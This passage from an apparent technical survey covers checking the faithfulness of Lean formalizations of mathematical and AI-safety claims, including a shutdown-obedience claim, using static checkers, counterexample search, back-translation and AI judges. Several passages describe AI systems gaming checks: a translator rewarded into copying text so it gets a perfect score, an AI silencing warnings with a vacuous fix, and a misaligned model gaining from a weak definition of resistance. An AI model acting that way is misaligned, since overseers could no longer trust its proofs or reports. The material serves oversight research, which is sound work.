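All these rates include statements that nobody could prove, but Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) audited only proved ones in *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning*. They used Lean to choose between competing answers to 378 mathematics problems. One small model proposed answers, and another, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, turned the problem and each leading answer into a Lean statement. A proof of the statement counted as evidence for the answer.

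The system proved 314 statements. An automatic check classified 73.6% as true and not trivial, but after reading 45 examples, one person estimated that only about 43% were faithful to their problems. In one case the answer to the problem was 129, and the proved statement was

∃ n, n > 125 ∧ n = 129,

which means that there is a number greater than 125 that equals 129. This is true whatever the problem was. In 8% of the problems, the system even proved a statement for a wrong answer.

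The 43% is a rough estimate, made by sorting the proved statements into types and weighting each type by its frequency. Simple arithmetic identities made up 40% of the total, and all six that the annotator read were faithful. If the true rate for this type were 70%, six out of six would still happen about one time in eight. Statements about existence or divisors made up another third, and none of the six examples was faithful. The translator is also a small, old model, so 43% is not a good estimate for current models.

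The audit still illustrates how keeping only the provable translations favours weak ones. When Bourigault and colleagues switched to Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, a translator trained for theorem proving, the share of problems with a proof rose from 28% to 79%, but that rise is not by itself evidence of better translation.

### Will better models make the problem disappear?

When models worked without tools, the share of textbook statements whose translations the judge accepted rose from about 21% for GPT-5.2 to 83% for GPT-6 Astra, and most of the translations it still rejected were not wrong. The discouraging results from MathAtlas and the audit of proved statements come from small or older models. If progress continues at close to this rate, dropped conditions and misread conventions may soon be rare in ordinary mathematics.

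The main objection is that these tests use concepts with settled definitions, such as groups, so the translator only has to find the right names in Mathlib and combine them correctly. The GPT-5.2 agent was told not to invent definitions, but inventing them would be most of the work in formalizing the shutdown claim. Some benchmarks in advanced mathematics do not test translation. *AutoformBench* (2026), for example, supplies formal statements written by experts, so a high score is evidence of skill at proving theorems and building the supporting theory.

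*Definition Grounding in Theory-Level Auto-formalization* (Pan, Szegedy and colleagues, 2026) tests a situation closer to an alignment team's. It covers eight theories that Mathlib mostly lacks, including one from game theory, with a total of 102 definitions. Five frontier models each wrote the definitions for every theory twice. GPT-5.6 Sol then tried to state later results of the theory using those definitions. A set of definitions passes if GPT-5.6 Sol can state all of those results faithfully, without revising a definition or using a workaround.

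| Model | Passes, from the textbook's wording | Passes, from a clarified wording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 43.8% | 81.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 50.0% | 100% |
| All five models | 40.0% | 77.5% |

The clarified wording gives each definition separately, adds the missing edge cases and makes unstated assumptions explicit. This is much like pinning down an informal claim before translating it, and it had a larger effect here than the difference between the two models. The 100% result is encouraging, but Pan and colleagues wrote the clarified versions with the textbook's later results in view, so they knew which edge cases would matter. Someone writing a new alignment definition has no such textbook to consult, although test cases can serve a similar purpose. The measure also depends on usability, so a faithful but clumsy definition can fail. A definition can also pass without being what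 its author intended.

Results from large projects are less encouraging. Pan and colleagues cite a case study in which only 1 of 62 definitions was both correct and reusable. They also cite a project whose agents sometimes replaced a complicated object, such as a manifold, with an oversimplified one.

So better models will probably remove most mistakes in translating a definition that people have already made precise. They could also help make it precise by asking questions and proposing cases, but the author still has to choose among the readings of "resist". A misaligned model might also gain from a weak definition of resistance. No mathematics benchmark measures this risk, because a model has nothing to gain from mistranslating a theorem about groups.

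### Forty definitions

Small error rates add up when a claim needs many definitions. Suppose the shutdown claim needs 40, and each is faithful with probability 0.957. This number is borrowed from the expert's sample of 70 accepted statements, so it is not a measured rate for definitions. If the errors are independent, the probability that all 40 are faithful is

0.957⁴⁰ ≈ 0.17.

The result is very sensitive to the rate for a single definition:

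| Probability that one definition is faithful | Probability that all 40 are |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.01 |
| 0.957 | 0.17 |
| 0.99 | 0.67 |
| 0.999 | 0.96 |

A sample of 70 is too small to estimate the rate of faithful translation precisely enough. The 95% confidence interval runs from 88.1% to 98.5%, so the probability that 40 definitions are all faithful could be anywhere from less than 0.01 to 0.55. For a 90% chance, a team would need a rate of about 99.7% per definition.

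However, errors in one file are unlikely to be independent. A translator that misunderstands what the author means by "agent" may repeat the mistake wherever agents appear. Errors can also spread because definitions build on one another. For example, *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* discusses a ProofNet statement that covers only complex vector spaces, although the textbook also allows real ones. Any later theorem that relied on that statement would have the same restriction.

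When errors tend to occur together, more of them fall in the same files and more files have none. Suppose that with probability 0.03 the translator misunderstands a basic term and gets all 40 definitions wrong. Otherwise each definition is faithful independently, with probability 0.9866. A single definition is still faithful with probability 0.97 × 0.9866 ≈ 0.957, but the probability that all 40 are faithful is now

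0.97 × 0.9866⁴⁰ ≈ 0.57.

In the extreme case, where the definitions are either all faithful or all unfaithful, the probability that all are faithful is 0.957. If an error in one definition made errors in the others less likely, the probability would fall below 0.17, but it is hard to see why a translator would make errors in that pattern.

Correlation does not change the average number of unfaithful definitions, which is 40 × 0.043, or about 1.7 per file. Some would be harmless, but others would be serious, especially in a basic term such as "agent" that most of the other definitions use, so those terms are the first to check.

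## Testing a statement by machine

Programs can find many of the ways in which a formal statement differs from what its author intended, but no program can confirm that the two match. An author can run the tests in the table below, listed roughly from least to most effort, before asking anyone else to read the file.

| Test | What a failure shows | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| Static checker | An expression may not compute what it appears to | The statement contains no pattern on the checker's list |
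| Search for a counterexample | The statement is false | None of the values tried refutes it |
| Attempt to derive a contradiction from the assumptions | The statement is vacuous | The prover found no contradiction |
| Known good and bad cases | A definition gives the wrong verdict on a case | The definition is right about those cases |
| Attempt at a cheap proof (the test fails if the prover succeeds) | The statement may be too weak | The statement is not trivial for this prover |

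### Static checkers

A static checker searches a statement for expressions that often go wrong, such as subtraction on natural numbers. Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote theirs in Lean. When it finds a − b, it uses Lean to try to prove b ≤ a from the theorem's assumptions. For a division, it tries to prove that the divisor is not 0. It issues a warning only if Lean's quick methods fail. These methods succeed in only about 60% of the cases where the assumptions do guarantee the condition, so some warnings are false alarms.

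Suppose an AI system translates "the agent stops within ten seconds of a press by an authorized operator" like this:

```
def StopsInTime (op : Operator) (press stop : ℕ) : Prop :=
  stop - press ≤ 10
```

Here `press` is the second at which the operator presses the button, and `stop` is the second at which the agent last stopped. Static checks would warn that Lean cannot prove `press ≤ stop` and that the definition never uses `op`. Both warnings point to real faults. An agent that stopped at second 3, restarted, and then ignores a press at second 50 satisfies the definition, because 3 − 50 = 0 in Lean. And because `op` is unused, a press by a stranger counts the same under the definition as a press by an authorized operator.

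Writing `press ≤ stop → stop - press ≤ 10` is an easy way to remove the subtraction warning. Lean can then prove what the checker requires, but the agent that ignores the press still satisfies the definition, because `press ≤ stop` is false for that agent. A correct version is `press ≤ stop ∧ stop ≤ press + 10`. An AI system that aims only to remove warnings could easily choose the first version.

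A check for unused variables would have caught the loop γ in the GPT-5.2 agent's statement about logarithms. It would miss the similar error in "for every message the agent sends, there is a true message", because the condition "the agent sends" uses the message variable.

If a translator misspells a type or forgets to define it, Lean can treat the unknown name as an arbitrary type, and the file may still compile. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend turning this feature off with `set_option autoImplicit false`, so that Lean reports an error instead.

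### Counterexamples and contradictions

A counterexample checker substitutes small values, such as the integers from −10 to 10, and computes whether the statement holds. The one that Ammanamanchi and colleagues built refuted 79 statements in their 13 overlapping datasets. It works only where Lean can compute the answer for each value, which excludes most statements about groups or real functions. For those, someone has to run a prover on the negation. Isabelle has stronger tools. Quickcheck tries random values, and Nitpick uses a specialized logic solver to search for a small counterexample. Lean's richer system of types makes such tools harder to build.

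In the shutdown example, an agent might check its button every other second. The definition `Obeys` requires an agent to be off one moment after any press. A program that tries all eight possible patterns of presses in the first three moments finds that after a press at moment 1, the agent is still running at moment 2. The informal claim allowed ten seconds, so the agent's behavior is acceptable and the definition is too strong. The author could not have determined from the counterexample alone whether to change the agent or the definition.

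To test for vacuity, a checker ignores the conclusion and tries to derive a contradiction from the assumptions. Consider this theorem:

```
theorem agent_obeys (run : ℕ → Moment) (hw : World run)
    (t : ℕ) (hp : (run t).pressed = true) :
    (run (t + 1)).running = false := ...
```

Suppose `World` describes a model without an operator, in which nobody is pressing the button at moment 0 and the button's state never changes. Then `hw` and `hp` contradict each other. The checker built by Ammanamanchi and colleagues would probably miss the contradiction, because proving it requires induction on `t` and the checker uses only simplification and simple arithmetic. A prover would find it quickly.

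The author could also have written the same theorem with `Obeys run` as its conclusion and only `hw` as an assumption. The test would then find nothing even with a perfect prover, since `hw` on its own is consistent. The condition that never holds is now inside the definition of `Obeys`. It is safer to prove directly that the interesting situation can occur:

```
example : ∃ run t, World run ∧ (run t).pressed = true := ...
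```

A proof of this shows that somebody can press the button in the model. In the model without an operator, no such proof exists.

### Known good and known bad cases

The author's plain-language test cases can become small theorems, often called sanity lemmas. For `Obeys`, the author might describe two runs, in both of which somebody presses the button at moment 5:

```
def goodRun (t : ℕ) : Moment := ⟨t == 5, decide (t ≤ 5)⟩
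def badRun  (t : ℕ) : Moment := ⟨t == 5, true⟩

example : Obeys goodRun := ...
example : ¬ Obeys badRun := ...
```

In `goodRun` the agent is off from moment 6, and in `badRun` it runs forever. Lean can prove both lemmas easily, so `Obeys` classifies these two runs correctly. If the author can't prove a lemma, they can try to prove its negation. A proof of the negation would show that either the definition or the expected verdict is wrong.

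The bad case matters more for a safety claim, since a definition that every agent satisfies passes every good case. Neither lemma would show that `World` has no operator, because both runs include their own press.

Trying to formalize the test cases can expose a gap before anyone proves anything. Of the seven test cases for the informal claim, only one, an agent that keeps working after a press, can be written in terms of `Moment`. The other six need a wire, an operator with beliefs, or a second agent.

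### A proof that comes too easily

The last test is to give the statement to a prover and see whether it finds a proof sooner than expected. The best-known example is Paul Erdős's problem 124. According to Alexeev's December 2025 blog post *Formalization of Erdős problems*, the mathematician Thomas Bloom set up a website for Erdős's problems around May 2023, and progress on them sped up as people noticed which ones they could solve. In late November 2025, Aristotle, a prover made by the company Harmonic, proved the Lean version of problem 124 on its own.

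The problem starts with different whole numbers d₁, …, dᵣ, all at least 3, such that

1/(d₁ − 1) + … + 1/(dᵣ − 1) ≥ 1.

The numbers 3, 4 and 7 are an example, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. Is every sufficiently large number a sum of powers of these numbers, if each power of each number may appear only once? The difficulty depends on whether d⁰ = 1 counts as a power. If it does, the powers of 3, 4 and 7 in order of size are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16 and so on. There are no gaps between the possible sums as long as each new term M is at most 1 more than the sum of all earlier terms. Suppose dᵉ is the smallest power of d not yet on the list. Then dᵉ ≥ M, and the powers of d already on the list add up to

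(dᵉ − 1)/(d − 1) ≥ (M − 1)/(d − 1).

Summing this over all the d's gives at least M − 1, which is enough. Without the 1s, the list starts with 3 and the argument fails at once.

In the Lean Zulip chat thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard responded to the news by asking someone who knew the problem to confirm the Lean statement. Bloom then explained that Erdős had asked two versions. The harder one appears in a 1996 paper he wrote with three co-authors, and the easier one, which Aristotle proved, appears in two problem collections from 1997. According to Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, Alexeev had judged the Lean statement faithful to a strengthened form of the problem on the website.

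Ammanamanchi and colleagues call the case a misformalization, but the fault, if there was one, seems to have been in the source. Bloom considers the Lean version a correct formalization of something Erdős did ask, and says it is pure speculation that Erdős miswrote the problem in 1997. A reviewer who carefully compared the Lean code with the 1997 wording would have found nothing wrong. People went back to the 1996 paper because the proof was easy.

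A short proof is a reason to reread the statement, but it does not establish that anything is wrong with it. Buzzard argued that most interesting problems are unlikely to have a short proof. Another participant, James Hanson, objected that nobody can rule out a three-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Bloom offered an innocent explanation for this case: probably no one had seriously tried.

For problem 480, the fault was in the Lean code. Baez reports that Aristotle found a trivial proof by exploiting a formalization error, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues identify it as the condition m ≠ 0 in place of n ≠ 0. The problem asks whether every infinite sequence of numbers between 0 and 1 has infinitely many pairs m, n with

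|xₘ₊ₙ − xₘ| ≤ 1/(√5 · n).

If n is 0, the left side is 0, and so is the right side, because Lean evaluates 1/0 as 0. A static checker would have flagged this division too, since the statement does not guarantee that n is nonzero.

Nobody knows in advance how hard a new shutdown theorem is to prove, so its author needs a sharper version of the test. The author can replace the particular agent with an arbitrary one and ask the prover again. If the prover still succeeds, the theorem contains no information about the particular agent. This check detects the model in which nobody presses the button and the definition by which every agent is net beneficial. It does not detect the button reading, because a proof that the agent never cuts the wire can be long and depend on every detail of the agent, even though the agent may still lie to its operator.

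### Giving a translator false claims

The tests so far examine one statement, whereas Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, use a prover to test the translator. They took 12,784 reasoning steps from mathematical solutions that people had marked as correct, then had a language model alter each step slightly to make it wrong. Eight AI systems translated both versions into Lean, and a prover tried to prove or disprove each translation.

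If the prover disproves the translation of a correct step, the translator has introduced an error. If it proves the translation of a wrong step, the translator has made a "silent correction". In one example, the original step involved a number x with 3ˣ = 5 and the value 45, and the altered step replaced 45 with 51. The translator Kimina correctly made x a real number when translating the original step, but made it a natural number when translating the altered one. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the translation of the wrong step was vacuously true.

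Cornish and colleagues combine the failures into a lower bound on how often a translator is unfaithful. Suppose a translator receives 100 correct steps and their 100 altered versions. The prover disproves 4 translations of correct steps and proves 30 translations of altered ones, and in 10 cases the translator produces nothing usable. The bound is (4 + 30 + 10)/200 = 22%. A weak prover can only lower this number, because it misses failures. The bound also misses any change of meaning that leaves true statements true and false ones false. For example, a translator that turned every correct step into 0 = 0 and every wrong step into 0 = 1 would get a bound of 0%. The method assumes that the altered steps are wrong, which three AI judges confirmed for 97.8% of them on average.

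All four specialized translators often made silent corrections. Goedel, the best of them at translating correct steps, made the most on the three harder datasets. Cornish and colleagues suggest this is a side effect of training translators to produce correct Lean. Four general-purpose models, since superseded, made far fewer.

Goedel still had the best overall bound of the specialized translators, because the bound also counts missing output and Goedel rarely failed to produce output. For someone checking a safety claim, missing output is harmless but a silent correction is dangerous. If an agent resists shutdown, a translator that silently corrects the claim that it doesn't can lead to a valid proof that seems to support the claim. A team choosing a translator should therefore look at the rate of silent corrections separately. It could also run a small test with its own sentences, such as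 "an agent that keeps running after every press obeys the button", whose translations should be disprovable.

### Two answers from one template

*Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* describes the test that flagged 1.8% of the problems formalized by GPT-5.6 Sol for having two provable answers. The test replaces the answer in a formal statement with a gap, then tries to prove the statement with different values in the gap. In one problem, some children share 12 candies and each gets 4, so there are 3 children. The formal statement required only that the answer divide 12, and the prover proved it for both 3 and 6.

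When three smaller, openly available translators wrote the statements, the prover found at least one provable answer for 46% of them and two for 5.4%. So at least 12% of the statements with any proof were wrong. Two AI judges examined 225 flagged statements without knowing why they had been flagged. Both called 17 of them faithful, missing errors that the proofs had exposed, and reversed all 17 verdicts after learning that two answers were provable.

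The provers in this experiment had extra training that rewarded them for proving two answers at once. In one comparison, a prover with 119 billion parameters but without this training flagged 1.9% of the statements, while a trained one with 1.7 billion flagged 2.7%. Ordinary provers look for one proof and then stop, so a team using this test should ask explicitly for a second answer.

An alignment claim rarely asks for a number, but its author can still make a gap in it:

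```
∀ t, (run t).pressed = true → (run (t + 1)).running = ___
```

With `false` in the gap, the statement is the condition in `Obeys`. With `true`, it means the agent keeps running after every press. If anyone ever presses the button, at most one of the two can hold. In the model without an operator, a prover can prove both, which exposes vacuity that a check of the listed assumptions might miss. The test would not detect that the claim omits lying, because only one answer may be provable even when the definition is narrow.

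### Probing consequences

Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, test a formal statement by checking what it implies and what implies it. A language model reads the informal claim and proposes "probes", which are statements that should or should not imply the claim or follow from it. A prover then checks whether the same implications hold for the formal statement. For example, the claim that a function continuous on a closed interval is uniformly continuous should not apply to f(x) = 1/x on the open interval from 0 to 1. A translation that dropped the word "closed" did apply to this function, so the probe refuted the translation.

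The method found 89.6% of the faulty statements in a set that Mohammad and Sheikh had altered by fixed rules, and it wrongly flagged 3% of the faithful ones. An AI judge found 63.3% at the same rate of false alarms. The result probably overstates the method's accuracy, because the probes target the same four kinds of error that the rules introduce. But the method also agreed with experts on 384 real machine translations almost as closely as the experts agreed with each other.

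The method has trouble with statements that are true but too weak. Mohammad and Sheikh's example is the theorem that a continuous function f on a nonempty compact set K attains its maximum. Swapping the quantifiers gives "for every y in K there is an x in K with f(y) ≤ f(x)", which is trivial, since x can be y. Both versions are true, so a strong enough prover can derive either from the other, or from 0 = 0. Their prover can also search Mathlib, which contains the original theorem. The probes can separate such statements only if the prover is too weak, or has too little time, to prove them outright.

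They also describe a kind of error that the probes cannot detect, but their example does not fit. The claim is that a group homomorphism with trivial kernel is injective, and the translation replaces groups with monoids, whose elements need not have inverses. They say every probe gives the same result for both versions. But the monoid version is false, so a search for counterexamples should catch the error. For example, the map from pairs of natural numbers to their sum sends only (0, 0) to 0, yet it sends both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to 1.

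Probes work better on definitions than on finished theorems, because a definition such as `Obeys run` holds for some runs and fails for others. `Obeys` mentions only the moment right after a press, so an agent that is off at moment 6 and switches itself back on at moment 7 satisfies it. The author might expect `Obeys run` to imply that the agent stays off until somebody restarts it. The lemmas about `goodRun` and `badRun` did not reveal this gap.

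### Comparing with a reference statement

If a faithful formal version already exists, a program can compare a new translation with it. A method called BEq tries to prove each statement from the other and counts them as equivalent if both attempts succeed. The original BEq uses a language model as its prover, while Poiroux and colleagues' versions use fixed proof scripts, which take less compute and are easier to reproduce.

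A program that tests whether two formal statements are equivalent has to restrict what its proofs may use. With all of Mathlib available, Lean could ignore the first statement and prove the second from the library, so any two known theorems would count as equivalent. Poiroux and colleagues therefore do not let Lean's library search cite anything except the other statement. This restriction makes the program miss many real equivalences. Their better version, BEq+, recognized 48.3% of the correct translations in their labelled ProofNet set, compared with 30.9% for the simpler one. A failed comparison is therefore weak evidence that a translation is wrong. Even a successful comparison can mislead if the reference is wrong, and nearly a third of the original ProofNet references contained mistakes.

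This method cannot be used for most alignment claims because they have no reference. The author is still trying to produce a faithful formal version of "the agent does not resist shutdown". A team can instead collect several translations and compare them with each other. Poiroux and colleagues raised GPT-4o's accuracy on ProofNet from 31.0% to 45.1% by generating 50 translations of each exercise, discarding those that did not compile, and choosing among the rest by methods such as a majority vote. But translations by the same model can share a mistake, and if the informal claim omits assistants without buttons, all 50 will probably omit them too.

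Disagreement between translations is more informative. If one version of `Obeys` implies another but not the reverse, some run satisfies only the weaker version, and the author can decide whether that run should satisfy `Obeys`. Monty, a tool by Liu and colleagues, presents programmers with such questions. Because the programmer's claim may be false, Monty keeps both the most plausible translation that passes its tests of the program and the most plausible one that fails, and the programmer chooses between them. Someone formalizing a safety claim should do the same, rather than keep only the translation that a prover can prove.

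## Translating the statement back and asking an AI judge

Many people who know what a shutdown claim should rule out cannot read Lean. Back-translation turns a formal statement into ordinary language so they can compare it with the original claim. An AI judge, a language model asked to decide whether a formal statement is faithful, can make the same comparison when there are too many statements for people to read.

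The usual procedure has three steps:

1. A language model, the back-translator, receives the Lean statement and the definitions it uses, but not the informal claim.
2. It describes in plain English what the statement guarantees.
3. The judge compares this description with the informal claim and reports any difference.

*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why the back-translator should not see the claim. A program is supposed to remove the front element of an array, but its formal specification keeps everything from index 0 up to the next-to-last element, so it removes the last element instead. A back-translator that is given only the specification writes "all elements except the last one", and the judge detects the conflict. A model that has just read "removes the front element" may well read that into the specification.

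The test of back-translation used 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal statements, in Lean and three other languages. A third of the pairs contained harmless rewrites, such as a double negation, so that a judge could not succeed just by noticing an edit. The score averages the share of faithful statements accepted and the share of faulty ones rejected. On Lean, back-translation scored 87.9%, compared with 83.2% for a judge that saw the claim and the code together, along with a list of harmless rewrites and typical errors.

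This improvement is partly misleading for a safety claim. Back-translation raised the share of faithful Lean statements accepted from about 70% to 87%, but it also nearly tripled the share of faulty ones accepted, from 4.1% to 11.6%. A team could run both methods and investigate any statement that either one rejects. The benefit also depended on the judge. In a variant where the judge also saw the code, back-translation added up to 27 points for the weakest model and nothing for the strongest. As models improve, back-translation may be useful mainly for helping people read the statement.

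The question put to the judge matters too. The prompt in *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026) asks whether the back-translation implies the original, and whether the original implies the back-translation. Two yeses earn the top score of 3. If only the back-translation implies the original, the Lean statement is stronger than the claim and gets a 2, which counts as acceptable. Normally, a statement that does not imply the original gets a 1. This suits a safety claim, where weak statements do the most damage. (The prompt lists missing hypotheses among the reasons for a 1, but a missing hypothesis normally makes a statement stronger.)

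### When a name gives the answer away

One example is the theorem `¬ Resists agent` under the narrow definition of `Resists`, by which an agent resists only if its policy chooses `cutWire` in some state.

A back-translator that sees only the theorem, or that sees the definition but relies on its name, will write "The agent does not resist shutdown". This matches the informal claim word for word, so the judge accepts the translation. The judge would also have accepted it if resisting shutdown had been defined as `False`, so that no agent could count as resisting shutdown.

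Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, found that their back-translations tended to repeat the names of the formal predicates verbatim. A more worrying example comes from a student project by Shebzukhov (2026), *Improving Lean4 Autoformalization via Cycle Consistency Fine-tuning*, which trained a small translator by rewarding it when the back-translation of its Lean code resembled the original text. The average similarity rose from 0.51 to 0.67 on problems the model had not seen. But when the Lean code looked a lot like English, the back-translator sometimes reproduced the original sentence exactly, and the translator got a perfect reward whether or not the code was right.

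The obvious remedy is to replace defined terms with their definitions and give everything else a meaningless name before the back-translator sees it:

```
theorem T : ¬ ∃ x : A, f x = c := ...
```

A back-translator can now accurately write only "f never takes the value c". The author then supplies a glossary: A is the set of states, f is the agent's policy, and c is the action of cutting the wire. The description becomes "the agent never cuts the wire", and a judge has a fair chance of noticing that the description does not mention lying. Somebody has to check the glossary against the model, because `cutWire` can mislead as easily as `Resists` if the action does something else in the model. Comments have to be removed as well. The unfolding can stop at Mathlib's reviewed definitions, since otherwise a single integral would fill pages. For a file with 40 definitions, it is probably easier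 to back-translate each one separately, starting with the most basic.

*AIProver* (2026) already describes a system whose back-translator is told to write out the definitions that a theorem uses. But nobody seems to have published a test of whether renaming symbols or unfolding definitions makes a judge catch more errors. A team could run a small test by giving its judge a few definitions that the team knows are bad, with and without their names.

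A program with fixed rules can also do the back-translation. *Symbolic Informalization* (2026) argues that rules can cover an entire formal language and still produce fluent text. Such a program would not fill in a missing condition, because it does not guess what the author meant. It would still turn `Resists` into "resists" unless somebody had first replaced the name with its definition.

### The longer round trip

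Amrollahi and colleagues add two steps. A model formalizes the back-translation again, and a solver tests whether the two formal versions are equivalent. The final verdict therefore rests on a proof rather than a judge's opinion, and the method needs no reference statement. They tested it on 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law, using a simpler logic than Lean's, and the solver settled each comparison in under a second. When the two versions differed, a model identified the faulty step and repaired it, up to three times.

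Their main result is that rules that fail the equivalence test show 1.4 to 2.5 times as much drift as rules that pass. To measure drift, they had a separate, much smaller language model compare each original rule with its back-translation, and they counted a rule as drifted if that model classified the two texts as contradictory or unrelated.

| Rules and model | Drift among rules that passed | Drift among rules that failed | Ratio |
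|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.4% | 13.6% | 1.45 |
| Traffic, GPT-5.2 | 13.7% | 34.6% | 2.52 |
| Wildlife, Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.2% | 45.5% | 1.88 |
| Wildlife, GPT-5.2 | 20.0% | 37.5% | 1.88 |

So the figure does not mean that a failed rule is up to 2.5 times as likely to have a wrong formalization. The groups of failed rules are also small. For example, the 13.6% is 3 rules out of 22. One researcher compared 25 formalizations with the original rules without knowing the solver's verdicts, and found minor errors in 1 of the 14 that had passed and 3 of the 11 that had failed. A difference at least that large in the expected direction would arise by chance about one time in five.

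A more basic problem is that the equivalence test never uses the original claim. Suppose the first translation of the shutdown claim omits the part about lying to the operator. An accurate back-translator describes what is left, an accurate translator formalizes that description, and the two formal versions are equivalent. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that a dropped condition can pass in this way. If the last two steps are always accurate, every first translation passes, however bad. The test can still be informative in practice, presumably because a text that is hard to translate causes errors at more than one step. Liu and colleagues likewise caution that a successful round trip is not always a reliable sign of a correct first translation.

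A failure is weak evidence too, since 8 of the 11 failed formalizations in the human check were faithful. The second formalization starts from different wording, and wording affects the result. *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing* (Moore and Shah, 2026) replaced the ProofNet exercises with back-translations of their reference statements. The share of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's first attempts that compiled rose from 37% to 47%, while GPT-4o-mini's fell slightly. Newer models may be less sensitive to wording.

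Undefined vocabulary is a further obstacle for alignment claims. Amrollahi and colleagues gave every model a fixed list of almost 200 predicates, so both formal versions used the same terms, but the list declares predicates such as "hunts" without defining them. That is reasonable for hunting regulations, which a court can interpret. With the shutdown claim, two versions could match completely on "not `Resists`" even though nobody has defined resistance.

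### Herald's judge and human readers on miniF2F

The reported accuracy of 97% for the translator Herald came from a back-translation judge. Ospanov and colleagues ran nearly the same judge on two translators and had Lean experts check the translations as well. These are the results for the original miniF2F test set:

| Translator | Attempts per problem | Accepted by the judge | Accepted by people |
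|---|---|---|---|
| Herald | 128 | 97.5% | 62.7% |
| Herald | 1 | 49.6% | 55.3% |
| Kimina | 128 | 98.4% | 90.6% |
| Kimina | 1 | 58.6% | 88.1% |

With one attempt, the judge was stricter than the people and must have rejected at least a third of the Kimina translations that they accepted. With 128 attempts, it was far more lenient, especially towards Herald. Ospanov and colleagues suggest that the judge is more likely to hallucinate when there are many samples and is more conservative when there is only one. A simpler explanation is that the judge behaves the same way each time but has 128 chances to make a mistake.

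The gap of almost 35 percentage points for Herald is not the judge's false-positive rate, because the experts read only the first compiling translation of each problem, whereas the judge presumably credited a problem if it accepted any of the 128. If the first translation was wrong and the fortieth was right, the judge was correct to accept the fortieth, but the problem still counts as a disagreement. Nobody read the translations that the judge accepted, so the data don't show how much of the gap comes from the judge's mistakes and how much from correct later translations.

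### Many attempts against one judge

Suppose that a judge wrongly accepts 5% of bad translations, which would be a good result for most current judges. If a translator produces 128 bad translations and the judge's errors are independent, the probability that it accepts at least one is

1 − 0.95¹²⁸ ≈ 0.999.

Even a much better judge does not withstand many attempts:

| Bad translations wrongly accepted | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 128 attempts |
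|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.999 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

Real errors are not independent. If a translator makes the same mistake 128 times, a judge that catches it once will probably catch it every time, so the true probability is lower than the calculated one. Still, the calculation shows why a judge's acceptance is weaker evidence when someone has kept trying until they got it.

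How much less depends on how often the translator succeeds. Suppose the judge accepts 70% of good translations and 5% of bad ones. If half of the attempts are good, about 93% of the accepted ones are good. If the claim is hard and only 2% of the attempts are good, the share is

(0.70 × 0.02) / (0.70 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) ≈ 0.22,

so almost four out of five accepted translations are wrong. An alignment claim with many new definitions could easily be this hard.

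An agent that revises its draft until a judge approves is also making repeated attempts, and each revision responds to the judge's objections. Shebzukhov's translator went through the same process thousands of times during training. A team should therefore record how many versions it submitted and keep at least one check that it did not use to choose among them.

### How good newer judges are

Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on 92 benchmark problems with known errors, asking about six types of error for each. It found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. It did best on wrong definitions and worst on errors in the informal problem itself. They recommend using such a judge as a first screen, with people making the final decision. This is practical for one shutdown theorem, where checking three false alarms for every real error may take an afternoon.

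Long statements are harder to judge. *SHADOWBENCH* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a panel of three frontier models from different companies, each voting three times, to judge formalizations of postgraduate and research-level theorems. Of the statements the panel accepted, experts considered only 23.5% faithful, and the panel accepted only 9.3% of the statements that experts considered faithful. The panel agreed with the experts in 78.5% of cases, less than the 82.2% that a judge would have achieved by rejecting everything.

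On ProofNet the same panel looked much better. Of the statements it accepted, 86.5% were faithful, and it accepted 88.9% of all the faithful statements. But it agreed with experts only 80% of the time overall, the same as if it had accepted every statement that compiled. ProofNet's reference solutions contain no extra definitions or lemmas, while those in Han and colleagues' benchmark contain 4.5 on average. This difference matters for alignment because a formal shutdown claim would contain more than either.

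Han and colleagues prefer a method that doesn't rely on a judge's opinion. For each theorem they prepare "shadows", smaller theorems that together are equivalent to it. If the theorem is "A implies B and C", the shadows could be "A implies B" and "A implies C". Lean then checks whether a new statement implies every shadow and whether the shadows together imply the statement. The results agreed with experts in 98.8% of cases. Because the shadows come from a reference statement, the method cannot be used to check the first formal version of a new claim.

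A judge may also do better if it has to compare the texts piece by piece. In *FYAN*, Zhao, Zou and colleagues (2026) have a model break down the informal text before it sees any Lean code, then match every object, assumption and conclusion with a part of the formal statement. Ordinary code computes the verdict from the worst match, so good matches elsewhere cannot make up for an assumption that has no counterpart. On 300 statements, half of which experts had labelled as inconsistent with their text, this audit caught 87.3% of the inconsistent ones, compared with 82.0% when the same model was asked directly.

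That advantage is fragile. Some runs of the audit produced no valid record, and if those count as acceptances, the audit's rate drops to 82.7%. The audit also rejected 39 statements that the experts had accepted, compared with 8 for the direct judge. After a stricter review overturned 56 of the experts' favourable labels, the audit's lead widened, with 77.7% against 63.6%, but the review applied the same standard that the audit's rules encode. Zhao and colleagues argue that the false alarms are worth accepting, because each one requires only one more round of translation, while a missed error carries over unnoticed into every theorem that builds on the statement. The same reasoning applies to safety claims.

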